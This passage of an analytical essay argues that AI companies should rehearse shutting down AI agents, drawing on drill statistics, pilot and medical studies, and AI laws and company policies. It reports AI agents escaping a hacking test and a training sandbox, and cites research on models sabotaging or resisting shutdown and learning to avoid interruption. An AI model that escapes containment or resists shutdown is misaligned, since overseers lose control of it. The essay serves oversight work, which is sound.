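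In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to inspect plants' drill evaluations every two years instead of every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Plants may also now write the detailed scenarios for the mock attacks that test their security guards, using targets and attack routes that the NRC selects and subject to its review. After the current three-year cycle, plants will run these exercises while the NRC observes. A plant can make its own scenario easier without meaning to, so outsiders will have less reason to trust the results.

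### How little a few successes prove

A company that holds one shutdown drill a month collects 24 results in two years, far fewer than a nuclear plant's 120. Suppose its team fails in a proportion p of drills and the drills are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

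upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 successes and no failures, the bound is still about 14%, or one failure in seven.

| Successes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed with monthly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 months |
| 20 | 14% | 1 year 8 months |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | 25 years |

Even a mediocre team can have a perfect record by chance. A team that fails one drill in ten on average has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. One failure in 20 drills raises the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on a team's failure rate to about 22%.

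A company can't wait 25 years for proof, and by then the agents, staff and software would have changed too much for the early results to mean much. It can learn faster by testing some steps separately. For example, software can pause a test agent a thousand times overnight to check that the command works, which leaves the full drills for the steps that need people. Each step has to be very reliable, though, because a stop fails if any step fails. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, the stop succeeds only 77% of the time.

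The upper bound also applies only to the kind of emergency the team practised. Twenty successes in a familiar scenario that managers announced in advance give no upper bound on the team's failure rate at 5 a.m. with a fault it has never seen.

### What to record for each step

An average response time can hide drills in which the team responded too late. Suppose harm begins 15 minutes after the first sign of trouble, and a team's six drills take 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 33 minutes. The average is 10 minutes, well within the limit, but the team was too late in one of the six drills.

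Now suppose that nobody notices the problem in the last drill. That drill has no response time, so the average covers only the other five and falls to 5.4 minutes, even though the team did worse. The share of drills completed within the time available avoids this flaw because an unfinished drill counts as a failure. The company should report that share together with the slowest time and the reason for it.

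Drill scoring needs separate results for each step, since retraining the engineers will not help if they spent most of the time waiting for permission.

| Step | What to record | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Time from the first sign until someone responds | The team needed a hint |
| Judge what it is | The team's explanation, in writing, before anyone reveals the answer | The explanation would have led them to stop the wrong thing, or nothing |
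| Decide to stop | Time from the explanation to the order, including any wait for permission | The order came too late to prevent the harm |
| Carry out the stop | Time from the order until each program ended | The stop did not reach a program it should have reached |
| Confirm that everything has stopped | How many programs were running when the team announced that it had finished | Any number above zero |

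A team could pass every drill by stopping the system whenever anything looks odd. To detect this, the company needs some drills in which the odd sign is harmless and the right decision is to carry on. It can then apply signal detection theory to the whole team. If the team stops the system in 18 of 20 dangerous scenarios and 2 of 20 harmless ones, its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.6. If it stops the system in 18 of 20 scenarios of each kind, its sensitivity is zero, although its record in the dangerous scenarios is the same. A company may still prefer a team that stops too readily if pauses do little harm.

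### Familiar drills and unfamiliar emergencies

Scores are useful only if people who do well in drills also do well in real emergencies. In 2013 Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of this with 18 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots faced abnormal events that they regularly practise, such as an engine failure, presented both as in training and in less predictable ways. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to every emergency in its familiar form. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and frequently struggled or made critical errors.

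The pilots clearly knew the correct responses but lacked practice in recognising when to use them, because in ordinary training, as Casner put it, "people know exactly what's coming and when". An upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from the 18 perfect results, would have been about 15%, and it would not have helped an examiner predict how the pilots coped with the unfamiliar versions.

Dutch researchers found a similar effect in 2017, when they had 20 pilots recover a simulated aircraft from a stall. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it.

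Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO then tested whether a different kind of practice would help. In their 2018 experiment, 20 airline pilots each practised for about half an hour with a failed engine or rudder on a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Ten repeated the same failures in blocks, and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. For the other ten, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. Their runs came in pairs, and before the first run of each pair they knew only that something would go wrong.

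All 20 then flew a circuit from an unfamiliar airport. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The practice had taught them how to handle uneven thrust, but not how to land in that condition.

| Result in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
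| Average power of the good engine at the critical speed (lower was safer) | 56% | 19% |
| Average rating of how well they understood the events, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Three pilots in the predictable group increased the power as they began to lose control, which made the problem worse. They had repeated the correct responses many times without learning how thrust, speed and control were connected.

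During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the faults, so a manager comparing the two methods by training scores would have chosen the worse one. This is a strong reason to judge a drill programme by a separate, unrehearsed test.

The groups did not differ significantly in another surprise test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to engines or rudders. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots a principle they could apply to new problems of the same kind, but it did not make them better at handling surprise in general. The groups were small, and because the pilots took the test straight after practising, the experiment cannot show whether the advantage would last for months.

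For people who oversee AI agents, the principle might be that an agent can act only through the access it has. Drills could vary how the agent got that access, which systems it reached and what the first warning looked like, so that the team learns to trace access and cut it off. A team that practices only with stolen passwords might learn only to reset passwords.

### How quickly skills fade

Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 studies in a 1998 analysis of how well people retain skills they have stopped using. Performance had dropped by about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training, and by about 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

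Mental skills faded more than physical ones, and Casner and colleagues also saw this in airline pilots. Most of what a team learns in a shutdown drill is mental, so it probably fades faster than physical skills do.

The analysis shows that a year is too long, but not how often people should practise. Research on resuscitation is more helpful because instructors can measure chest compressions precisely on a manikin. In a 2019 trial by Robert Anderson and colleagues, 167 health workers practised at randomly assigned intervals. A year later, the researchers tested how many could perform excellent resuscitation, with at least 90% of compressions at the right depth and speed and with full release between them.

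| Interval between practice sessions | Excellent after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was much better than the other schedules, while practising every three months was only slightly better than once a year. In each short session, people repeated a two-minute attempt until they got it right. In a 2011 study by Marilyn Oermann and colleagues, nursing students who practised for six minutes a month kept or improved their skills over a year, while those who did not practise got worse.

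An AI company could reasonably copy the short monthly session for basic actions, such as logging in to the stop control, pausing a test agent and checking that it has ended, and run longer, more varied drills less often. But monthly practice may be more than these actions need. The trial's standard was strict, chest compressions require fine control of depth and rhythm that revoking a password does not, and a written checklist prevents some forgetting. The company should therefore treat monthly practice as a starting point and test it. It could give teams a surprise drill one, three or six months after their last session, and adopt the longest interval at which they still do well.

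### Evidence from real emergencies

On 11 September 2001, the investment bank Morgan Stanley had nearly 2,700 employees in the South Tower of the World Trade Center. Rick Rescorla, the bank's head of security, had made them practise evacuating every few months. After the first plane hit the North Tower, an announcement told people in the South Tower to stay in their offices, but Rescorla ordered the bank's staff to leave, and all but about a dozen survived.

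The bank's survival rate alone cannot show that drills work, though people often cite it as proof. The second plane hit the South Tower above the bank's floors, and about 99% of everyone below the impact zones in the two towers survived, whether or not they had drilled. The practice may still have saved lives, especially by making people willing to leave against official advice.

Long-term improvement in an industry is equally hard to interpret. American nuclear plants have reported their drill scores since 2000. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) found that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% over 25 years. Since 2020, plants have also had about half as many reactor trips a year as in the first five years. But these figures measure how often trouble starts, and drills mainly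 teach people how to respond to it. Plants also improved their equipment over the same period. The NRC uses the trend to justify fewer inspections and does not attribute it to drills.

Maternity wards offer better evidence, because their emergencies are rare for any one midwife but common enough for researchers to count. In shoulder dystocia, the baby's shoulder gets stuck after the head has emerged, and staff have only minutes to free it. In 2008 Tim Draycott and colleagues compared births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol before and after it introduced compulsory practice on a mannequin. Injuries fell from 30 of 324 babies with this complication (9.3%) to 6 of 262 (2.3%). A fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but other improvements at the hospital could explain part of it.

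A Dutch trial avoided this problem by choosing at random which maternity units to train. Annemarie Fransen and colleagues reported in 2017 on 24 units, half of which sent their teams to a one-day course in a simulation centre. Across almost 29,000 births, the odds of injury from shoulder dystocia were about half as high in the trained units, but the trial's main outcome, the combined rate of serious complications, did not change. The shoulder dystocia result only just reached statistical significance and was one of several examined, so it could be a fluke, though it agrees with the Bristol figures. Together, the two studies make it likely that practice helps with a specific emergency that has a known remedy and little time to apply it. They are much weaker evidence that practice makes teams better at emergencies in general.

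Comparisons between organisations that chose to drill and those that did not are harder to trust. In 2018 Karen Josey and colleagues compared American hospitals by how actively they rehearsed cardiac arrests. At the more active hospitals, 43% of patients who had a real cardiac arrest survived, compared with 32% at the others. But hospitals that rehearse more may also have more nurses, newer equipment and managers who take safety seriously, and any of these could improve survival on its own.

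Timing can also make drills look more effective than they are, because organisations often start drilling after an unusually bad year and the next year would probably be better anyway. Drills can improve results without making anyone more skilful. When Google discovered in a drill that its emergency conference line held only 40 callers, it could fix the line, which would improve the next response even if the engineers remembered nothing from the exercise. This is a real benefit, but a company might get it more cheaply by inspecting its equipment.

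A company with one serious AI incident a year cannot learn much from comparing incidents, but it could assign drills to teams at random and then test them with an unfamiliar, unannounced drill. If it had 20 on-call teams, it could randomly choose ten to practise varied scenarios every month while the other ten kept their existing training, and then test all 20 after six months. A difference like the pilots', with nine successes against two, would be convincing. A result of eight against six could easily be luck, and the company would have to repeat the test before deciding which training to keep.

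## What laws and AI companies' policies say about practising a stop

An organisation that may have to stop an AI system needs a means of stopping it, a plan for who uses that means and when, and practice carrying out the plan. It can have any one of these without the others. In Google's first disaster drill, almost nobody could find the emergency plan. Knight Capital's staff could change the software on every server but had no procedure for an emergency. In September 2026 Axios quoted President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them", which describes at most a means of stopping AI systems.

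Lawmakers have focused on requiring ways to stop AI systems and plans for doing so. Of the rules in the table, only the one for trading firms, which is older than today's AI models, requires regular testing.

| Rule | What it asks for | Means, plan or practice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems | Means |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework, and reports of serious incidents within days | Plan |
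| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk | Plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Plan |
| US AI Kill Switch bill | The ability to stop a model and cut off its users | Means |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | A kill function, a policy for using it and a yearly test | All three |

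### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run an electricity grid. Their makers must design them so that overseers can notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

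Knowing about a bias does not protect people from it very well. In Skitka's flight experiment, participants followed the computer's wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training. An employer could probably meet the training requirement with a slide presentation, and the overseer might then press the stop button for the first time in an emergency.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Whatever the date, an AI company's internal hacking evaluation, like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

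Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties and can show they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare this code with Chinese and American rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A company that follows the code writes a safety framework before releasing a model and defines tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It also estimates when its models will reach that tier, so that the authorities can prepare. The code singles out four risks, including loss of control.

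The code gives a company two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines may help the authorities warn others, but they are too long to help with the stop. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from their first foothold to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

### California and New York

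California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws make large AI developers publish how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take. SB 53's 24-hour reporting deadline is shorter than any in the European code, and a company that has to meet it must at least have decided who is responsible for reporting.

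OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European code, and it is a good example of what such laws produce. OpenAI has an incident response plan with procedures for judging an incident's severity and deciding whom to notify. Its response teams look for the cause and contain the damage, and may hold a retrospective afterwards "if needed". The framework does not commit OpenAI to running drills.

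OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year. A review like that can reveal that a plan names a team that no longer exists, but not whether the team would respond to a page at 5 a.m.

### The trading rule

The European Commission's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading goes further by requiring trading firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every market. A firm's compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can use it.

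The firm also needs a policy for using the kill function, trained staff, and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Those arrangements must cover managing the shares and unfinished business that remain after the shutdown. The firm must review and test all of this every year. Knight Capital, an American firm that fell into disarray five years earlier, had almost none of these measures.

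Even this rule lets the firm decide how realistic the test is. A firm might satisfy it with a meeting about who would press the stop button, whereas American regulators tell reactor operators and airline pilots which emergencies to practise. But trading orders are also easier to stop than an AI system, because cancelling them is the same action every time and they do not start other processes or evade cancellation, as an AI system might.

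### The AI Kill Switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the California congressman Ted Lieu, would require the largest AI companies to maintain a "technical capability" to "stop inference" of a model, "terminate user access", suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use, and "shut down such technology". It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing.

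The power to suspend particular users is a sensible addition. In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone because it could not tell which users the government's order covered. To use this power, a company would still need to know enough about its users to identify the ones to suspend.

Lieu's draft of 13 July does not require companies to test or rehearse any of the four abilities. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, and it could recommend drills in those standards. As the draft stands, officials would check a company's stop only after ordering the company to use it. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This is a strong rule for the last step of a stop,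 which OpenAI got wrong in July, but it would not help find faults before an emergency.

The penalties also do little to encourage testing. A company that lacked the required abilities could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order up to $20 million a day. But a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception protects a company that finds a fault in a drill and repairs it. Without it, companies would have a reason not to look for faults. On a plain reading, the exception also protects a company whose untested stop fails during a real emergency, if the company fixes it within 30 days. It would be better to limit the exception to faults that a company finds in its own tests.

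It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's incident in July. The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", such as a model pursuing unintended goals or interference with a shutdown. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they broke out, but it is debatable whether the test was still structured testing when they reached Hugging Face's servers.

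The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems that refineries and chemical plants already use. The comparison is fair, but those plants also run proof tests to check that the systems work. Lawmakers have so far adopted the switch without requiring such tests.

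Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off the electricity quickly, which is the most obvious last resort. Cutting it off might not work anyway, since data centres in two recent cases lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. A tabletop exercise with a few lawyers and a data-centre engineer would probably have exposed both problems in an afternoon.

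### OpenAI's yearly drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its first policy on catastrophic risks, gave an internal advisory group the job of calling for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies and to help the company work out how its responses would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture".

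That last aim now looks farsighted, because two employees later warned executives about poor monitoring and were told that the tests had to move quickly. The promise was modest, since OpenAI only recommended a yearly frequency, gave its leaders the final say, and did not commit to publishing any results.

The next version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) withdrew even this. Its list of changes includes the words "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a "more durable approach" of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses).

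OpenAI had a reasonable case, because models change so fast that a yearly drill can be out of date within months, while automated attacks can run every night. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was investing in this kind of automated testing, using its own models to test the boundaries of its research systems against simulated attacks.

Red-teaming mostly tests whether a safeguard holds, while a drill shows what people do when it fails. On 27 June 2026 the security tool worked, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping, a weakness that red-teaming the tool would not have revealed. OpenAI could get both kinds of evidence at once by letting some simulated attacks page the on-call staff without telling them the attacks are simulated.

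An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework lists ways the company could show that its oversight of a model works. One is a study in which suitably expert users "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". OpenAI would have to run something very like a scored drill to produce that evidence. But the study is only an example, and OpenAI could instead show that software blocks the harmful action outright.

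Nobody can know whether the yearly drills would have prevented the incident in July. The 2023 policy was mainly about how the whole organisation would respond to a fast-moving emergency, so the engineers on call in June might never have taken part. A drill about an obvious catastrophe also would not have prepared them for an ambiguous alert from a hacking test.

OpenAI promised in August 2026 to revise the 2025 framework but had not replaced it by September. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company still used it to classify its new model, Astra, as its first with critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was still working on a way to codify its safety practices for training.

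The company has clearly improved its plan since July by adding the 30-minute rule, but its August announcement of the rule did not bring back the yearly drill. It has also had to improve its means of stopping a model. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. A live exercise using the same switch on the same kind of training run might have found the fault first.

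OpenAI introduced its Control Room system seven weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every research workload that runs a model, and stops the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. A dead-man's device on a train works the same way, and this design should remove one way for a kill switch to fail unnoticed. The system also makes drills easier, because staff can stop one workload from a central place and check the result.

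### Other companies' promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied for most of 2025, contained a firmer promise than OpenAI's. Anthropic promised to write emergency procedures for pausing a training run, responding to a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and dealing with severe jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards). It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready.

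The third emergency included restricting access to a model as a last resort. Something similar happened with Fable in June 2026. A general jailbreak exercise would have given staff practice in withdrawing a model, but it would have exposed the missing nationality check only if it had included an order that covered only some users.

A company can also drop a promise of this kind by publishing a new version of its policy, as OpenAI's 2025 change shows.

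Practising a stop is not a standard part of AI companies' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and identifies nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights. Eight of the companies state conditions under which they would halt a model's development. Drills are not among the nine elements, though the list would not include a promise made by only one or two companies.

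The conditions for halting development concern a decision that managers take over days or weeks, after an evaluation shows that a model has become too capable for its safeguards. They are also easy to mistake for an emergency stop, but a company could meet them all and still be unable to stop a runaway agent quickly outside working hours.

Chinese companies have made similar commitments to test their models. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to do so throughout the models' working lives and to deal promptly with any risks they found.

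Some AI companies may be practising in private. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and others as making contingency plans and running through scenarios of a runaway AI. Outsiders can judge these exercises only if the companies publish the results, as American nuclear plants have done with their drill scores since 2000.

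### Proposals for more practice

The most direct call for drills comes from a report for the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report recommends that AI developers set out how staff should escalate a problem and "conduct regular training exercises" to make sure the escalation process works. It also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

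The missing threshold matters for drills as well as real incidents. Without one, a team that stops the system at once and a team that waits two hours can both claim to have followed the procedure, and an evaluator has no standard for judging them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives its own evaluators such a standard.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends different responses depending on why people lose control of an AI system. If it happens by accident, for example because many agents are interacting too fast for anyone to follow, automatic circuit-breakers should cut the agents off, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should authorise increasingly strong measures, from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies.

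The two responses need different kinds of practice. Engineers can test a circuit-breaker hundreds of times with nobody else involved, as they would any other automatic trip. The stronger measures depend on officials making very disruptive decisions under pressure. No government is going to black out a region for practice, so officials would have to rehearse these decisions in tabletop exercises.

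Gruetzemacher also warns that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies of itself, which could start up again once people relax the restrictions. A drill for this kind of emergency should therefore continue past the stop and make participants decide when it is safe to restart. OpenAI misjudged this in a mild way when it restarted on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet a day later.

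China has gone furthest in including AI accidents in national emergency planning. As Zhang and colleagues describe, its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies offering generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and divide the response into the same four phases China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

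Zhang and colleagues propose adding a requirement that Chinese developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards. They compare their focus to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. That preference is understandable, since preventing a fire is better than escaping one, but their proposal for "emergency preparedness" leaves out shutdown drills, the equivalent of fire drills.

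### A government exercise

American officials have held at least one tabletop exercise with AI companies, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes. In June 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gathered more than 50 experts from governments and companies at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, where they spent four hours working through a cyberattack on an AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for such exercises.

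The clearest benefit was that officials and companies learned whom to contact in an emergency. This is useful because Hugging Face did not know in July 2026 that it needed to talk to OpenAI. CISA planned to include what it had learned in a guide to AI security incidents.

In the 2024 scenario, though, the AI system was apparently the target of the attack. The participants practised sharing information about an attacker and had no reason to discuss who would switch off an AI system that was carrying out an attack.

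## The case for drills over passive monitoring, premise by premise

Almost no law or company policy requires the people who oversee AI systems to practise stopping them. The argument that companies should do so anyway, and take some of the time from watching, runs as follows:

1. On-the-loop oversight is worth having only if a person's rare interventions come in time.
2. Passive monitoring neither keeps people attentive nor teaches them how to respond.
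3. Practice makes people better at judging a problem, deciding to stop, carrying out the stop and confirming it.
4. So some of the hours that people now spend watching would do more good if they spent them on drills.

The argument supports moving only some of the hours spent on monitoring to drills. If a company replaced monitoring with drills altogether, its team would be well practised at shutting the system down, but nobody would be watching to tell them when to do it.

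### What a timely intervention is worth

Oversight has some value even without timely emergency stops, because people who supervise agents also improve their ordinary work. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use its agents, the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to correct it or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

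A late stop can also be worthwhile. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders acted too late to protect the company's stored secrets, but the agents might well have done more damage if nobody had stopped them. Timing matters most when the harm happens all at once and nobody can undo it, as when an agent publishes private data.

Stops of any kind seem to be uncommon. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models from different companies to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, legal authority was usually what was missing in cases such as fraud and deepfakes, and technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. Drills can reveal that one of these is missing but cannot supply it. Perez did not look for lack of practice, so little can be inferred from these figures about how often drills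 would have helped.

### What people learn from watching

The evidence that attention fades is strong for people who only watch, but weaker for supervisors who have something to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also wears down the judgement and skill that oversight requires. They describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and because companies train models partly on people's approval, training may reward models for producing more of it. This is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened.

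However, watching teaches people what normal operation looks like. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, and a responder who has never read an agent's ordinary logs will struggle to recognise unusual ones. Some watching therefore prepares responders to judge alerts, and a company that eliminated it would probably make its drills less useful.

### What people learn from practice

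The evidence for practice is strongest in emergencies with a known remedy, such as when a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. There seems to be no published trial of shutdown drills for people who oversee AI agents, so the case for those drills relies on evidence from other fields and on incidents, like OpenAI's, in which people noticed a problem but did not stop it in time.

Perez describes another case on an escalator in the Boston transit system, where the danger was visible and anyone could press the stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two briefly tried to pull him free, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee did. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders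 to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

The second rescue may have been faster because of the campaign, the news coverage of the death or who was nearby. Even if the campaign was the reason, it was a reminder and not a drill. A company should start with a similar reminder, telling everyone where the stop is and that they may use it, because this costs almost nothing.

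### A model of a timely stop

The chance of a timely stop is the product of three probabilities: that someone notices the problem, that they decide correctly once they have noticed it, and that they then carry out and confirm the stop in time. Whether to move hours from monitoring to drills depends on which of these steps fails most. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | Notice | Decide correctly | Carry out in time | Timely stop |
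|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Better monitoring | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Drills | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 43% |
| Poor noticing, no drills | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| Poor noticing, with drills | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.6% |

Better monitoring multiplies the chance of a timely stop by 1.33, while drills multiply it by 2.4. If people notice only one problem in twenty, drills still multiply the chance by 2.4, but the team fails more than 96% of the time even with them. In that case the company should improve its alarms first, because raising the chance of noticing a problem from 0.05 to 0.6 would multiply the chance of a timely stop by twelve. In general, the company should work on the step it can improve by the largest factor, which is usually the weakest one.

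A company can also use the model to estimate how much watching it could give up for drills. Suppose staff spend two hours of a 40-hour week on drills and nobody watches during that time. The chance of noticing falls from 0.6 to 0.57, and the chance of a timely stop is 41%. The company would do worse than at the start only if the chance of noticing fell below 0.25. This assumes that two hours a week are enough to produce the gains in the table, which the company would have to test.

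The three chances affect one another. A monitor that catches subtler problems gives the team harder cases, so the team may decide correctly less often. A late alert leaves less time to carry out the stop. The weakest step can also change within weeks. OpenAI's responders had an alert on 27 June and made the wrong decision, but from 7 to 19 July they had no alert, so a drill on how to respond would not have helped.

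### Objections

The model already includes the assumption that drills do not detect anything. An unannounced drill can reveal that a dashboard doesn't show certain programs, but somebody then has to improve the dashboard.

Drills also tend to become rituals, as the Patriot crews' drills did. A company that runs the same exercise every quarter on a quiet weekday morning should expect the same result. Surprise, variation and honest scoring help, but they take effort, and a company unwilling to make it might do better to spend the money on its alarms.

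A related worry is that people learn only the scenario they expect, like the pilots who practised predictable failures and then crashed in the surprise test. For AI agents, the expected scenario is probably a dramatic escape. Perez cites evidence that agents more often drift into violations through a series of sensible-looking steps. In one study, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance. A drill could therefore take responders through twenty reasonable steps and ask them when they would intervene. Some drills should also include a forged order to stop. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name.

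Frequent stops cost money and might make people stop too readily. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. But *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that people avoid an emergency stop when restarting is slow and expensive. The paper recommends a smaller intervention, in which the person takes over briefly while the system stays ready to resume.

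*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent, to isolating it, to terminating it. Axios describes MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. With controls like these, people can practise choosing the smallest stop that will work, which makes both drills and needless real stops less disruptive. They will sometimes choose a stop that is too small, so drills should include cases where only the full stop is enough.

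*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether people can oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. If an agent can cause harm within seconds, people can't intervene in time, and the company needs an automatic stop. Some failures are slower. OpenAI's agents were active for weeks, and at several points people had hours or days to intervene.

The hardest objection to answer is that an AI system may behave differently in a rehearsal. Perez reports that in one set of experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a separate benchmark built from realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. The experiments differed in many ways, but Perez notes that models often suspect a test, so neither figure shows what they would do in real use. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to make such tests more realistic by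 inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents' work. Still, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a long-running model failed in new ways that the company's earlier evaluations had missed, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

A drill should therefore test whether people can stop an agent without its cooperation. As Perez explains, a model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into actions. People can halt that software by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. This answers much of the objection, but an agent may have found another route, as OpenAI's did. Stopping harmless scripts shows that a team can work its controls, but doesn't show that it can stop an agent that resists. Repeated drills may also affect the behavior of a model that is still learning. Laurent Orseau and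 Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning systems can learn to avoid or seek interruptions, so companies should keep records of drills out of training data.

### Deaths in lifeboat drills

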